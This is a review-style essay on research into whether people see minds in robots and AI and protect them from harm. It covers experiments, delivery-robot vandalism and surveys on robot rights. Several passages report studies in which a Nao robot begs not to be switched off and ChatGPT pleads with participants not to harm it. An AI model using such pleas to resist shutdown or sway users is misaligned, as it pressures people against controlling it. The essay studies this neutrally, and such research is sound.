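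People's concern for a well-behaved robot may not depend on whether they think it has a mind. In *It feels, therefore it is*, Koban and Banks (2023) combined six studies of how 967 people judged a humanoid robot. People who thought the robot could feel emotions were more likely to say it had a mind, but those who thought it could tell right from wrong and understand other people were not reliably more likely to say so.

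Participants in the conjoint experiment had to choose one of the two beings even if they thought it was fine to harm both, so the results show which machines people prioritize, not how much they care about any of them. Participants also read descriptions and never saw a robot, and a line in a table saying that something has a "human-like physical body" is much less likely to arouse pity than the sight of a humanoid falling over. National surveys better measure how many people want any protection for robots, and other experiments test whether people who express concern would hold back from hurting one.

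### When harm makes people see a mind

People object more to the abuse of a robot that looks or acts human, but the abuse itself could also make a robot seem more human. In 2013 *The Harm-Made Mind* reported four experiments in which people attributed more mind to a robot, a corpse or a patient in a vegetative state after learning that somebody had deliberately harmed it. The robot was George, a "highly complex social robot" that a scientist had stabbed with a scalpel, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*. In a fifth experiment, harm led people to attribute less mind to victims who were plainly conscious.

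The usual explanation is that people think of a wrong as involving a wrongdoer who intends it and a victim who feels it. When they see somebody being cruel to a machine, there is a wrongdoer but no obvious victim, so they suppose that the machine can feel. If this effect were common and strong, abusing robots would itself make people want to protect them.

Later studies have given mixed support:

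- *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* (2017) found that people also see more mind in a robot when somebody helps it, so harm is not the only trigger.
- In the experiment with the taser and the flower, Küster and Swiderska gave some of the avatars a burn on the face. The burn made people see more mind in human and robotic avatars alike, but it made no reliable difference whether the hand held a weapon or a flower. This suggests that people respond to a visible injury, whereas the original explanation stresses the intention to harm.
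- Küster and colleagues expected people to see more mind in Spot and Atlas after watching somebody mistreat them, and did not find it. People actually thought Spot less conscious when it was the victim. But they had seen the unharmed Spot open a door, so the mistreated Spot may just have had less chance to impress them.

Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) ran the most careful test, reported in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*. They publicly registered their predictions and methods, then repeated the story of George in two experiments, with 429 and 677 people. In one version of the story, a man called Dr Richardson regularly oils George's circuits, and in the other he regularly stabs George's sensors with a scalpel. In the first experiment, he acts out of envy of George's creator. In the second, he is the creator and is bored with keeping George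 running. The researchers also varied whether George could detect and show emotions, because they suspected that the original description of his "surprising emotional capabilities" had strengthened the effect.

The stabbing made people slightly more willing to believe that George could feel pain. In the first experiment, agreement rose from 2.61 to 2.95 on a seven-point scale when George could show emotions, and from 1.84 to 2.09 when he could not. On average, every group still disagreed that he could feel pain. George's ability to show emotions had a much larger effect than harm. It explained about 8% of the variation in these ratings in the first experiment and 14% in the second, while harm explained only about 1% and 2%.

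Reading about the stabbing did not raise people's overall estimate of George's mind. Wieringa and colleagues think two effects cancelled out. People who read about the stabbing rated George as more capable of feeling pain, and people who gave higher pain ratings also saw more mind in him. But among people who gave the same pain rating, those who had read about the stabbing saw less mind than those who had read about the oiling. The stabbing group may have played down George's mind to make the harm seem less serious, or felt for him at first and then reminded themselves that he was a machine. The second possibility fits the two-stage account that Keijsers and colleagues favour. It is less certain that two effects cancelled out than that harm made no overall difference, because the researchers controlled only whether Dr Richardson harmed George, not how much pain people believed he felt.

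If the effect is this small, it is not much of a problem for a rule that protects only the robots people anthropomorphise, since few robots would gain protection just because someone had started to hurt them.

People condemned Dr Richardson anyway. They rated the stabbing as far more wrong than the oiling, and expected a man who stabbed a robot to be much less caring and helpful towards others. The stabbing affected this expectation many times more than it affected how much pain they thought George felt. People did not think it reliably worse to stab a George who could show emotions than one who could not, although expressing emotions was one of the most important features in the conjoint experiment. The results may differ because participants in the conjoint experiment had to compare two machines and so look for something that set them apart, whereas people who read about a man stabbing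 a robot out of envy or boredom can condemn him without thinking much about what kind of robot it is.

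## Do people hold back from hurting a robot they see as having a mind?

People condemned Dr Richardson for stabbing George, but it is easy to condemn a man in a story. If seeing a mind in a robot were enough to stop people from hurting it, the robots that people anthropomorphise would hardly need legal protection. To find out whether it is enough, researchers have to give people a robot and a chance to mistreat it.

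### Telling people that a robot can think and feel

Keijsers and colleagues ran one experiment on how people judge the mistreatment of robots and another that also looked at how they treat a robot themselves. In the first, 193 people read online about someone mistreating a robot. The person tampered with its power supply, insulted it, refused to share money with it, or switched it off although it had asked to stay in sleep mode. Some participants read beforehand that the robot had its own personality and got upset when people mistreated it. Others read that it was only programmed to give that impression.

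Condemnation averaged 3.27 on a seven-point scale among people who read that the robot could think and feel, and 2.96 among those who read that it could not. The difference was small but unlikely to be due to chance, and both averages were below the middle of the scale.

The robot's response also varied. People condemned the mistreatment more when the robot protested emotionally (3.29) than when it did nothing (2.86), though this difference just missed statistical significance. Ratings for an unemotional protest did not differ reliably from either. People may have responded to the robot's apparent feelings or just disapproved of someone who ignored a request to stop.

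The second experiment used Vector, a robot small enough to hold in one hand, which expresses itself with its eyes and chirps. Sixty-seven people read one of the two kinds of introduction, then spent ten minutes with it. Following instructions, they stroked its back and asked it for a fist bump, but also called it a bad robot, held it in the air and shook it upside down. They then chose one of four reviews for the laboratory to display beside Vector at an open day. Keijsers and colleagues had written two of these to be condescending. One praised Vector for knowing "his place" and called it "just a silly little robot". Anyone who chose a condescending review counted as having humiliated the robot.

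People again condemned mistreatment more if they had read that Vector could think and feel (3.98 against 3.57, this time on a five-point scale). But those who had read this were not reliably less likely to choose a condescending review. Oddly, the more strongly people condemned mistreatment, the more likely they were to choose such a review. Each extra point of condemnation roughly tripled the odds, although Keijsers and colleagues had not planned this analysis and the estimate is very imprecise.

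Keijsers and colleagues conclude that making people feel empathy for a robot may not make them less likely to abuse it. The experiment is weak evidence for this, though it may be true. With only 67 participants, it could easily have missed a moderate effect. It is also unclear how much of a mind the participants saw in Vector. When the researchers tested the introductions on 51 other people, those who read that Vector could think and feel rated its mental capacities at only 2.64 out of 5, compared with 1.90 for the rest. Many of those told that Vector could think and feel presumably did not fully believe it.

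The reviews are a bigger problem. In the other condescending review, Vector is "not the brightest" but also adorable and cute to watch. People who rated this review beforehand put it near the middle of the scale for condescension. Someone who had grown fond of Vector might well choose it, and would probably also object to anyone shaking the robot. This would explain why people who condemned mistreatment chose condescending reviews, even if they didn't want to humiliate the robot. Bullying requires an intention to humiliate, and Keijsers and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure participants had one.

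### Why seeing a mind might attract abuse

The result would also fit the bullying paradox that Keijsers and colleagues point out, that seeming to have a mind gives a robot a stronger claim to decent treatment but also makes it worth bullying. A more convincing mind might make kind people hold back but unkind people more likely to hurt the robot, so that its average treatment stays much the same.

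An experiment that compares only averages cannot distinguish two opposite effects that cancel out from no effect. Researchers would need to measure beforehand how much participants enjoy hurting others, then test whether the effect of the robot's apparent mind depends on that enjoyment.

Some of the best evidence that people may hurt a robot they see as human-like comes from children. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* describes groups of unsupervised children punching, kicking and shaking a Robovie 2 in a shopping complex in Osaka. Nomura and colleagues, cited by Keijsers and colleagues, interviewed 23 children aged five to nine who had seriously abused a Robovie in a mall. Most saw it as more like a human than a machine, and about half thought it could perceive what they were doing. They generally said they were curious about its reactions or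 enjoyed abusing it.

But Nomura and colleagues interviewed only children who had abused the robot, so the interviews cannot show that seeing it as human-like encouraged the abuse. Children who walked past it politely may have thought it just as human-like. Being curious about a robot's reactions is different from wanting it to suffer. A five-year-old who hits Robovie to see what happens may be more like the viewers who wondered how many legs the six-legged robot could lose than like a bully. IEEE Spectrum also describes children who held a Furby, a talking toy, upside down. They knew it was a toy, but its protests made them worry that they were hurting it.

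Tan and colleagues found weak evidence that showing emotion may not make people more likely to defend a robot. During a game, an accomplice of the researchers abused Cozmo, a small robot. Participants attributed more emotion to Cozmo if it had celebrated its successes and mourned its losses, but they were slightly less likely to discourage the abuse. The difference was too uncertain to conclude much from it.

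### Toy dinosaurs, robot bugs and hammers

Darling's studies give more reason to think that people hold back. At the LIFT conference, she ran a workshop with Pleos, the toy dinosaurs that people tormented in the videos by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues. Participants named the dinosaurs and played with them before Darling asked the group to torture and kill them. Most people hesitated, according to YES! Magazine's *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?* (2015). Robohub's *Giving rights to robots with Kate Darling* (2013) reports that the group "killed" only one Pleo.

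The workshop was not a controlled experiment, so Darling could not draw firm conclusions from it. Participants may have felt sorry for the dinosaurs, but they may also have disliked breaking someone else's toys or looking cruel in front of other people.

In a controlled test, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015, *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*) asked 101 people to hit a Hexbug Nano, a small insect-like toy robot, with a mallet. Some people had watched it move and others had seen it lying still. Some had also read that the bug was called Frank, he was friendly but easily distracted, and his favourite colour was red. Others read about an unnamed "object" that had got out of the building and behaved oddly ever since.

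People who had read about Frank waited an average of 5.44 seconds before striking, compared with 3.53 seconds for people who had read nothing. The story about the unnamed object had a similar effect (6.06 seconds). Movement made no difference overall, but the stories clearly mattered only when the bug lay still, when people who had read either story waited 6.45 seconds and people who had read nothing waited 2.58. Darling and colleagues suggest that some people may dislike anything that moves like an insect, or that the bug's simple movements disappointed people who had just read about its adventures.

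People can hesitate because they are confused or because they think a robot is valuable. To see whether sympathy was involved, Darling and colleagues measured how much compassion participants generally felt for others. The more compassionate half hesitated for 6.39 seconds, and the less compassionate half for 3.55. When the bug lay still, more compassionate people tended to hesitate longer if they had read a story, but not if they had read nothing.

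This is fairly good evidence that some of the hesitation came from sympathy. It is weaker evidence that the sympathy came from seeing the bug as a person, because the story without a name or a personality made people hesitate about as much as the story about Frank. Perhaps saying that the object had got out by itself was enough to suggest that it had a will of its own.

However, people who hesitate before hitting a robot may still hit it. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes two earlier studies in which nobody refused to harm a robot. In one, every participant obeyed an instruction to destroy a small robot with a hammer, and most giggled or laughed as they did it. In the other, Bartneck and colleagues repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter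 tells people to give a student increasingly strong electric shocks, but used a robot as the student. Participants showed compassion for the robot and were uncomfortable, but all of them gave it the strongest shock. Only 40% of people did so in the corresponding Milgram experiment with a human student.

These participants were following orders, and their laughter may have been nervous, since Milgram's participants laughed too. The studies show that people can feel uneasy about hurting a robot and still do it. They are weaker evidence of what people would do if nobody told them to hurt it.

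### Robots that ask to stay on

Horstmann and colleagues gave people a freer choice. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week and answering simple questions with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Nao joked and talked about itself with some participants and was businesslike with others. An experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch Nao off if they liked. Nao begged about half of the participants not to and said it was scared that it would not "brighten up again".

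Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left Nao on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. Among those who switched it off, the plea increased the average wait from 4.7 to 10 seconds. Whether Nao had been friendly or businesslike did not reliably affect how many people left it on.

Fourteen people left Nao on, and some gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its will. A few said that they had a free choice, wanted to see whether Nao would continue the conversation, or were afraid of doing something wrong. So most seem to have treated Nao as though it had fears or wishes. Similarly, Briggs and Scheutz, whom Keijsers and colleagues cite, found that people telling Nao to knock down a tower it had just built were less likely to insist if the robot protested emotionally than if it kept silent.

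But 30 of the 43 people who heard Nao's plea switched it off. Some of the others may have left it on just because they were asked to, as people do when a computer displays a message not to turn it off. Researchers could rule this out by having Nao give a dull reason for staying on, such as that its motors needed to cool. Switching a robot off is also a doubtful example of harm, since somebody can switch it on again. Horstmann and colleagues think many participants probably saw nothing harmful in it unless Nao protested.

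People may also have hesitated because they were puzzled. They waited longest, over 14 seconds on average, when Nao had been businesslike and then suddenly begged. Horstmann and colleagues think the outburst clashed with people's earlier impression of Nao, so they needed time to make sense of it. If so, puzzlement caused much of the delay. Some people may have hesitated for the same reason when an experimenter asked them to hit Frank with a mallet.

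### Hurting ChatGPT for money

People had little to gain by switching Nao off, but in *Reluctance to Harm AI* (2025), Allen and Caviola offered 394 people a small sum of money in each of three rounds to "harm" ChatGPT. ChatGPT described its pain at length and pleaded with them to stop if they harmed it, and expressed gratitude and relief if they refrained. Most participants continued to believe that AI cannot really suffer, yet on average they harmed it in only 1.8 of the three rounds.

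A revised version, *Moral Concern for AI*, reports results from 498 people in the United States who played three rounds with the model GPT-4o. They harmed it in an average of 1.4 rounds and became less willing to do so in later rounds. Women and older people were more reluctant, and people who scored higher on selfishness and psychopathy were more willing.

Allen and Caviola conclude from these results that many people hesitate to harm an AI that responds to them, even if they think it feels nothing, but the averages alone do not establish this. People who chose at random would harm the AI in an average of 1.5 rounds out of three, which lies between the two results. Curious people would try both options to see what ChatGPT wrote. If the bonus was small enough, people might have turned it down just because "harm" sounds bad or because they wanted to look decent to the researchers.

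A control condition would help separate these explanations. The researchers could offer the same money for the same choice and still call it "harm", but have ChatGPT reply with a plain acknowledgement instead of pleading. If people then took the money in nearly every round, the pleading must have held many of them back. If they took it about as often as before, the pleading had little effect.

The control would also help interpret the other findings. People may have become less willing to harm the AI because its pleas moved them, or because they had satisfied their curiosity. Selfish people might have taken more of the money no matter what ChatGPT replied.

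A second comparison, with a human partner, would show how strong the restraint is. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues made one in *Algorithm exploitation*, using nine experiments with economic games. People expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human one but were less willing to cooperate in return. They would probably also spare a pleading human more often than a pleading chatbot. This would show only that their feeling for the chatbot was weaker or easier to override, not that they felt nothing.

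If a control confirmed that pleading holds people back, the result would fit the two-stage account that Keijsers and colleagues favour. People could respond to the pleading automatically and still deny, when asked, that ChatGPT can suffer. A machine's behaviour at the moment of harm might then affect how people treat it more than their beliefs about its mind do. Vector's introduction changed what people condemned but had no detectable effect on how they acted. Some people did act differently when Nao pleaded, although nobody had told them that it could feel.

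### Leaving an AI out of a game

An experiment at Imperial College London did include a comparison group. In *Humans mindlessly treat AI virtual agents as social beings* (Zhou, Porat and Van Zalk, 2024), 244 people each played Cyberball, an online ball-throwing game, with an AI agent and another human. In some games the other human threw the ball fairly, and in others only to the participant.

When the other human left the AI agent out, participants tended to make up for it by throwing the ball to the agent more often, as people do for an excluded human. They also felt more sympathy for the agent. But they did not think worse of the person who excluded it, although people usually do when the victim is human. Younger participants were less inclined to include the agent.

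Keijsers and colleagues found almost the reverse. Their participants condemned mistreatment but were no less likely to humiliate Vector, whereas the Cyberball players helped the AI agent without blaming the person who had excluded it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the players' actions and judgments differed because people include the agent out of habit but do not regard it as comparable to a human when they think about it.

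Throwing a ball to an AI agent requires no sacrifice, though, and being left out of a game is much milder than being beaten. According to Brogan, in *Humans protect AI bots from playtime exclusion, finds Imperial study*, the researchers also accept that Cyberball may not represent how people usually interact with AI agents, which is by speaking or writing to them.

### Attacks on delivery robots

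On the street, people can attack robots without an experimenter's permission. In late March 2026, two people kicked over an Uber Eats delivery robot in Philadelphia, the city where hitchBOT was destroyed. The robot had been there for 18 days and was the second that people had attacked in two weeks (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Uber Eats delivery robot gets kicked in Center City Philadelphia* (Chebanenko, 2026) reports that the two eventually set it back on its wheels. It is hard to tell from this whether they felt sorry for the robot or had just finished having fun.

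Companies often try to make such robots likeable. Kiwibot, which ran delivery robots at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted people to connect with them, and one student told The Bold Italic that seeing one felt like seeing a tiny animal. Other people on campus vandalised, harassed and knocked over the robots, according to Wilkins, in *Delivery Robot Companies in Trouble as Bot Become Targets for Vandalism*.

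Darling suggested to The Bold Italic that some people may enjoy kicking a robot because it seems sentient but they know it isn't. In this variation on the bullying paradox, the robot's apparent mind makes the kick satisfying, and knowing it feels nothing removes the guilt. But Darling also mentioned local tensions over the technology industry. Someone who kicks a delivery robot because they resent the company that owns it doesn't have to see a mind in it.

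Lindsay Ouellette of Temple University has tested some of these motives. *From Fiction to Friction* (Ouellette, 2025) summarises one experiment, in which people were more aggressive towards delivery robots after a description that dehumanised the robots. This counts against the paradox, since a bully who wanted a victim with feelings should have found the dehumanised robots less tempting. The result fits the evidence that people see less mind in a human victim before hurting them.

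In her dissertation, Ouellette also compared two reasons for kicking a robot: that it seemed to deserve it, for example because it was malfunctioning or in the way, and that the kicker would get $100. She told the Philadelphia news site Billy Penn that the money was the stronger motive, the opposite of what she had expected. Someone can kick a robot for $100 without any view on whether it has a mind. If Ouellette's results hold up, describing delivery robots in more human terms might protect them a little, but mainly from people who have nothing to gain by kicking them.

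## How much public support is there for protecting robots from cruelty?

People can dislike seeing someone kick a robot without wanting a law against it. The best evidence that such a law might be popular is the survey by Lima and colleagues, in which protection from cruel treatment was the only right that people favoured. Their support was slight, averaging 0.171 on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), or about a sixth of the way from neutral to "somewhat agree".

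It is hard to tell from an average so close to zero how many people agreed. If everyone had chosen either "somewhat agree" or "somewhat disagree", about 59% would have been in favour and 41% against. If most people were neutral, far fewer supporters could have produced the same average. The other rights all had clearly negative averages. Freedom of speech and copyright were the least unpopular, at about -0.39 each. The right to life scored -0.964, and only the right to hold assets scored lower (-0.980). So respondents leaned slightly towards protecting robots from cruelty, but were mostly content for someone to switch one off.

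The 1,270 respondents were Americans doing small paid tasks on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk. Only about 3% were over 64, and liberals outnumbered conservatives by 48% to 28%. Since older and more conservative respondents were more opposed to robot rights in general, the whole population may be less favourable than this sample. Lima and colleagues therefore repeated the survey with 164 people who matched the American population in age, gender and region. This group ranked the rights in much the same order, and its answers about cruelty overlapped with those of the first group by 88%. The average answer about cruelty is still uncertain, because it would have fallen below zero if the other 12% of answers had moved from "somewhat agree" to "somewhat disagree".

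Halfway through the survey, respondents read cards meant to correct misunderstandings about legal rights. Some explained that the law already treats companies and a river in New Zealand as legal persons. Support for the ten unpopular rights rose afterwards, but the average for protection from cruelty only went from 0.171 to 0.209, which could be due to chance. Lima and colleagues suggest that it had little room to rise further, but that can't be the explanation, because the scale went up to 2. It seems more likely that the cards made little difference because few people consider whether a robot could be a legal person when they think about cruelty.

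### Cruelty and the word "right"

Lima and colleagues also randomly varied the wording of the statements. They worded each one as a limit on what people may do (such as "No one should be able to turn off or kill AI programs"), as a description of what should happen to robots, or explicitly as a right. Support for protecting robots from cruelty was at least 0.39 standard deviations lower when the statement mentioned a right than with either of the other wordings (a standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread around their average). About a third of respondents saw each wording, and the overall average was only 0.171, so the average for the explicit wording was probably below zero. If so, respondents on average favoured protecting robots from cruelty only when the statement didn't mention a right.

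Lima and colleagues conclude that people find cruelty to robots unacceptable but don't think giving robots a right is a reasonable response. These views can be consistent, since one can object to cruelty to robots for the sake of human beings, as Darling does. But the survey didn't ask for reasons, and some respondents may just have found the word "right" too grand for a machine.

The word "right" did not lower support for every proposal. Support for a right to life was lowest when the statement said that no one should be able to turn off or kill robots. That wording makes clear what people would have to give up, while "robots should have a right to life" leaves it vague. Most people have no wish to torment a robot, so a ban on cruelty would not require them to give up anything. This may be one reason it was the only proposal they accepted.

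"Cruel" is a loaded word too. Hardly anybody is in favour of cruelty, so people tend to agree with a statement against it whatever the victim. A respondent who thinks, as Nell's definition implies, that nobody can be cruel to a machine has no good answer, because disagreeing would sound like approval of cruelty and agreeing would suggest that robots can be its victims.

### Four in five against abuse

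Another survey seems to show far more support. De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks asked 439 people in the United States, Europe and Asia to rate twenty possible rights on a seven-point scale for *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* (2022). They report that about 80% agreed that robots should have access to energy, receive updates, process the data they collect and not be abused. People were much less willing to let robots vote, own property or earn fair wages. Every statement began "Robots should have the right to", the kind of wording that had lowered support in Lima and colleagues' study.

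De Graaf and colleagues suspect that many people understood abusing a robot as damaging someone else's property. People who supported the right not to be abused also tended to support the rights to energy and updates, which a robot needs to work. Support for the right not to be permanently terminated instead went with support for the rights to vote and to receive fair wages. If they are right, most of the 80% want a protection that property law already provides, and they need not object when the man in Sparrow's example beats his own robot dog.

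The pattern of answers does not prove this, however, because it shows only which rights people judged alike. They might have judged freedom from abuse much like the rights to energy and updates because all three are modest demands that give a robot no power over anyone. De Graaf and colleagues think some participants may have treated these items as operating requirements instead of rights.

The 80% figure is also rather imprecise because it covers four rights at once. De Graaf and colleagues sorted their 437 participants into three groups by general outlook, and the two groups more favourable to robots had 344 people between them, which is close to 80%. The figure may therefore describe how many people were broadly positive about basic rights, and the share who objected to abuse in particular could be higher or lower.

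When participants in the same survey were shown a series of pictures, 61% chose a humanoid as closest to their idea of a robot. So when a pollster asks about "robots", many people probably imagine something like the Unitree G1 rather than a six-legged machine or a vacuum cleaner. But the picture people chose was only weakly related to how well they thought robots could interact with the world, and not reliably related to their willingness to grant robots rights. This doesn't contradict the experiments with videos, because choosing a picture is very different from watching someone kick a humanoid.

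De Graaf and colleagues also asked people how convincing they found 21 reasons for giving robots rights. The reasons fell into two sets, one mostly about thinking and the other mostly about feeling and suffering. People judged a human-like appearance much as they judged the thinking reasons, such as paying attention, learning and using language. This may seem surprising, because people pity robots that look like them, but they may have taken human likeness as a sign that a robot was advanced rather than vulnerable.

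People's beliefs about future robots mattered more. In the largest group, of 245 people, support for the basic rights was higher among those who expected robots to interact well, those who expected them to have emotions and warmth, and those who found the reasons about feeling convincing. But these three factors together accounted for only 17% of the variation in support.

### Robots that can suffer

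In other surveys, researchers tell people to assume that the machine can feel. In *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence*, Martínez and Winter asked 1,061 American adults to rate how much the law protects the welfare of nine groups and how much it should, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (as much as possible). One group was AI that can feel pleasure and pain, "assuming its existence". They also asked whether each group includes at least some "persons" in the legal sense. The table shows six of the nine groups.

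| Group | Protection people think it has | Protection people want | Share who say it includes legal persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the country | 62 | 94 | 91% |
| The environment | 40 | 85 | 54% |
| Animals | 41 | 73 | 48% |
| People of the distant future | 25 | 63 | 62% |
| Sentient AI | 24 | 50 | 33% |
| Corporations | 80 | 48 | 54% |

People wanted less protection for sentient AI than for any other group except corporations. About 35% thought sentient AI should be able to bring a lawsuit in at least some cases, the lowest share for any group. Martínez and Winter conclude that ordinary people do not think the capacity for pleasure and pain is enough for legal status.

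That conclusion may be premature. Respondents could have doubted the assumption while answering, or supposed that a machine's pain would be milder than a dog's. The question was also about welfare in general, so someone who wanted to ban the torture of sentient AI but give it no other protection might well have chosen 50, or 20. The scale itself is hard to trust, because people rated sentient AI's current protection at 24, although the law gives AI practically no protection for its own sake. The comparison between groups is more informative than any single number, and it suggests that people who accept laws against cruelty to animals would not automatically extend them to machines that suffer.

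The Sentience Institute has asked more specific questions in its *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022). For the first wave, it questioned 1,232 Americans in late 2021 and weighted their answers to match the census. One statement in the survey was that torturing sentient robots or AIs is wrong. Another was that they deserve protection from people who "derive pleasure from inflicting physical or mental pain on them". This is close to the ordinary meaning of cruelty and would cover Sparrow's man if his robot dog could feel.

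Pauketat and colleagues found that Americans opposed torture in principle but were not very willing to join a demonstration against the mistreatment of sentient AIs. Of those with an opinion, 75% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect and 48% agreed that they belong in the "moral circle", which the survey did not define. These percentages exclude respondents who chose "no opinion", on average about 17% for questions of this kind. If that rate applied to these two questions, about 62% of all respondents agreed about respect and 40% about the moral circle.

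These statements were about sentient machines, so the results don't measure support for protecting the robots that people kick today. Someone who is certain that the Unitree G1 feels nothing can agree that torturing a sentient robot would be wrong and still see no harm in shoving a G1. His agreement reflects a view about suffering, so it doesn't show whether he would protect a machine that only looks as though it suffers, which is the question Darling's argument raises. People can also think something is wrong without wanting a law against it. In 2023, 71% still agreed with the statement about respect, but only 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI.

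Some respondents may have had existing machines in mind when asked about torturing sentient AIs. In the 2024 wave, 17% of the national sample believed that sentient robots or AIs already exist, 45% did not, and 38% were unsure. The 17% may have been thinking partly of current chatbots. Researchers could find out by asking respondents which machines they had in mind.

Pauketat and colleagues recognise other problems. Most people already condemn torture, so using the word invites agreement. A long survey about sentient AI may lead respondents to think such machines are possible, and they may agree with statements they have never considered. But most respondents also agreed that robots and AIs should be subservient to humans, which makes it less likely that they were merely trying to sound kind.

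Support for a global ban on developing sentience in AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. Supporting a ban is consistent with wanting to protect any sentient machine that gets built anyway.

### Did ChatGPT change people's minds?

Lima and colleagues' study and the first AIMS wave both took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when few people had talked to a machine that could hold a long conversation. Attitudes may have changed less than the technology since then. When Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) ran the second AIMS wave with 1,169 people in April and May 2023, only nine of 93 comparisons with 2021 showed a reliable change.

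People felt more threatened by AI and saw more mind in existing systems, particularly an ability to think analytically. They also showed more moral concern for animal-like companion robots. It is odd that a chatbot's success would increase concern for robot pets, and one odd result among so many comparisons is weak evidence, although Pauketat and colleagues did correct for the number of comparisons. Agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect fell slightly, as did support for welfare standards, but these changes could be due to chance.

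Pauketat, Ladak and Manoli (2025) summarise the first results from 2021 and 2023 and call the level of moral concern surprisingly high. It was higher than the researchers had predicted, but that does not mean the public would support any particular law. The comparison also ends in spring 2023, so it cannot show what people think now that far more of them use AI.

### Concern for different kinds of machine

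One set of AIMS questions is more relevant to existing robots because it does not mention sentience. Respondents were asked how much moral concern they think they should show for eleven kinds of machine, including human-like and animal-like companion robots, cleaning and factory robots, "complex language algorithms" and video game characters. But they had read a definition of robots and AIs that included machines that may exist only in the future.

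In 2021, people showed more concern for some kinds of machines than others, and exact digital copies of human brains were among those that received more. Such a copy needs no face or body, so people were evidently not judging by looks alone. They also tended to be more concerned about machines they saw as more connected to humans. This fits the relational views of Gunkel and Coeckelbergh as well as it fits a preference for human likeness.

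The 2023 wave allows some closer comparisons:

- Human-like and animal-like companion robots received reliably different levels of concern, so a robot's form seems to matter when its role stays the same.
- Human-like companion robots and human-like shop robots also differed, so the role seems to matter when the form stays the same.
- Animal-like companion robots and human-like shop robots did not reliably differ. A robot pet can apparently get about as much concern as a humanoid that sells things.
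- Language algorithms differed reliably from all ten other kinds, including personal assistants, although many assistants run on such algorithms. Describing the same technology by its job instead of its workings may change how much people care about it.

All these differences were modest, and much smaller than the difference people see between machines and animals. The kind of machine accounted for only about 5% of the variation in concern. When the same respondents judged whether sentient AIs, animals and the environment belong in the moral circle, the differences among the three accounted for about 25% of the variation, and sentient AIs ranked last.

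The 2021 survey also measured how far people attribute consciousness, intentions or emotions to ordinary robots and computers. This tendency to anthropomorphise predicted moral concern less strongly and less consistently than a belief that artificial beings can contain a spirit. Owning a robot or an AI device made no reliable difference. People who often read or watched stories and news about AI tended to show more concern, perhaps because the stories moved them, or because people who already cared about robots sought the stories out.

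### Animals, nature or robots

In May 2026 the polling company Verasight asked 1,000 American adults whether "non-human entities (e.g., animals, nature, or robots) experience feelings". According to Verasight's *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* (2026), 68% agreed and 12% disagreed. The poll is useless for this subject because the question groups robots with animals and nature, so people who agreed may have been thinking only of animals.

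Verasight asked about animals, nature and robots in a single question, so the result is compatible with nearly everyone believing that robots feel nothing. Someone who is sure that dogs have feelings and vacuum cleaners don't would probably agree, as would someone who thinks that forests feel or someone who thinks that robots do, and the poll counts all three as the same answer. Someone who took the question to be about all non-human things together might disagree because of the robots, even with no doubts about dogs. Separate questions about animals, nature and robots would probably have produced very different answers, given how few people in the national AIMS sample believed that sentient machines already exist.

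A survey question about "robots" can cover very different machines. A respondent who agrees that people should not abuse robots may be thinking of a humanoid, a robot seal in a nursing home or a delivery robot that belongs to Uber, and might give a different answer for each.

### Who answers the questions

Results also depend on where researchers find their respondents. Many use Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies and offers a more balanced "representative sample". In late 2024 the Sentience Institute gave the AIMS survey to 1,510 Americans recruited this way and to a national sample of 1,099. The national sample matched the census more closely, including on education and income. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that the two samples gave reliably different answers on 82% of the questions.

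The 82% exaggerates how far apart the two groups were, because even a small difference can be statistically reliable in samples this large. On questions about how to treat sentient AIs, including respect, torture, damage and reprogramming, the national sample averaged 3.98 and the Prolific sample 3.79 on a seven-point scale, both just below the midpoint. But Prolific users showed clearly less moral concern for the eleven kinds of machine (averaging 2.51 against 2.94), and fewer of them wanted to ban the development of sentient AI (57% against 66%).

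This is surprising, because Prolific users knew more about AI and were more liberal, and both traits tended to go with more concern for how people treat sentient AIs. Differences in age, politics, experience with AI and other measured traits explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern for the different machines. Researchers therefore can't correct a Prolific sample just by weighting it to look like the country. Pauketat and colleagues don't know what else distinguishes people who take surveys on Prolific.

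Martínez and Winter recruited their respondents through the same "representative sample" option. Their average of 50 out of 100 for sentient AI may therefore be somewhat lower than the true figure for Americans, but they asked different questions, so the size of the difference is unknown. The comparison is not direct evidence about Mechanical Turk, which Lima and colleagues used, but it is a reason to be cautious about an average as close to zero as 0.171.

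Differences between Prolific users and the general population distort experiments less than opinion polls. Suppose researchers show half of their participants the abuse of a humanoid and the other half the abuse of a six-legged robot. If Prolific users care less about robots in general, both halves will give lower ratings, but the difference between them may still be accurate. Researchers should not treat the ratings themselves as the nation's opinion. Even the difference could mislead if a human-like shape affects Prolific users more or less than it affects other people. Pauketat and colleagues warn that a message that persuades Prolific users might not persuade the general population, but their comparison included no experiment that could show how often this happens.

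Few people in either sample had seen somebody abuse a robot. In the national sample, 4% had seen it in person and 13% had seen it in a gif or other visual media. On Prolific, the figures were 7% and 22%. Most respondents were imagining the abuse, and their opinions might change if they saw it in person.

### Outside the United States

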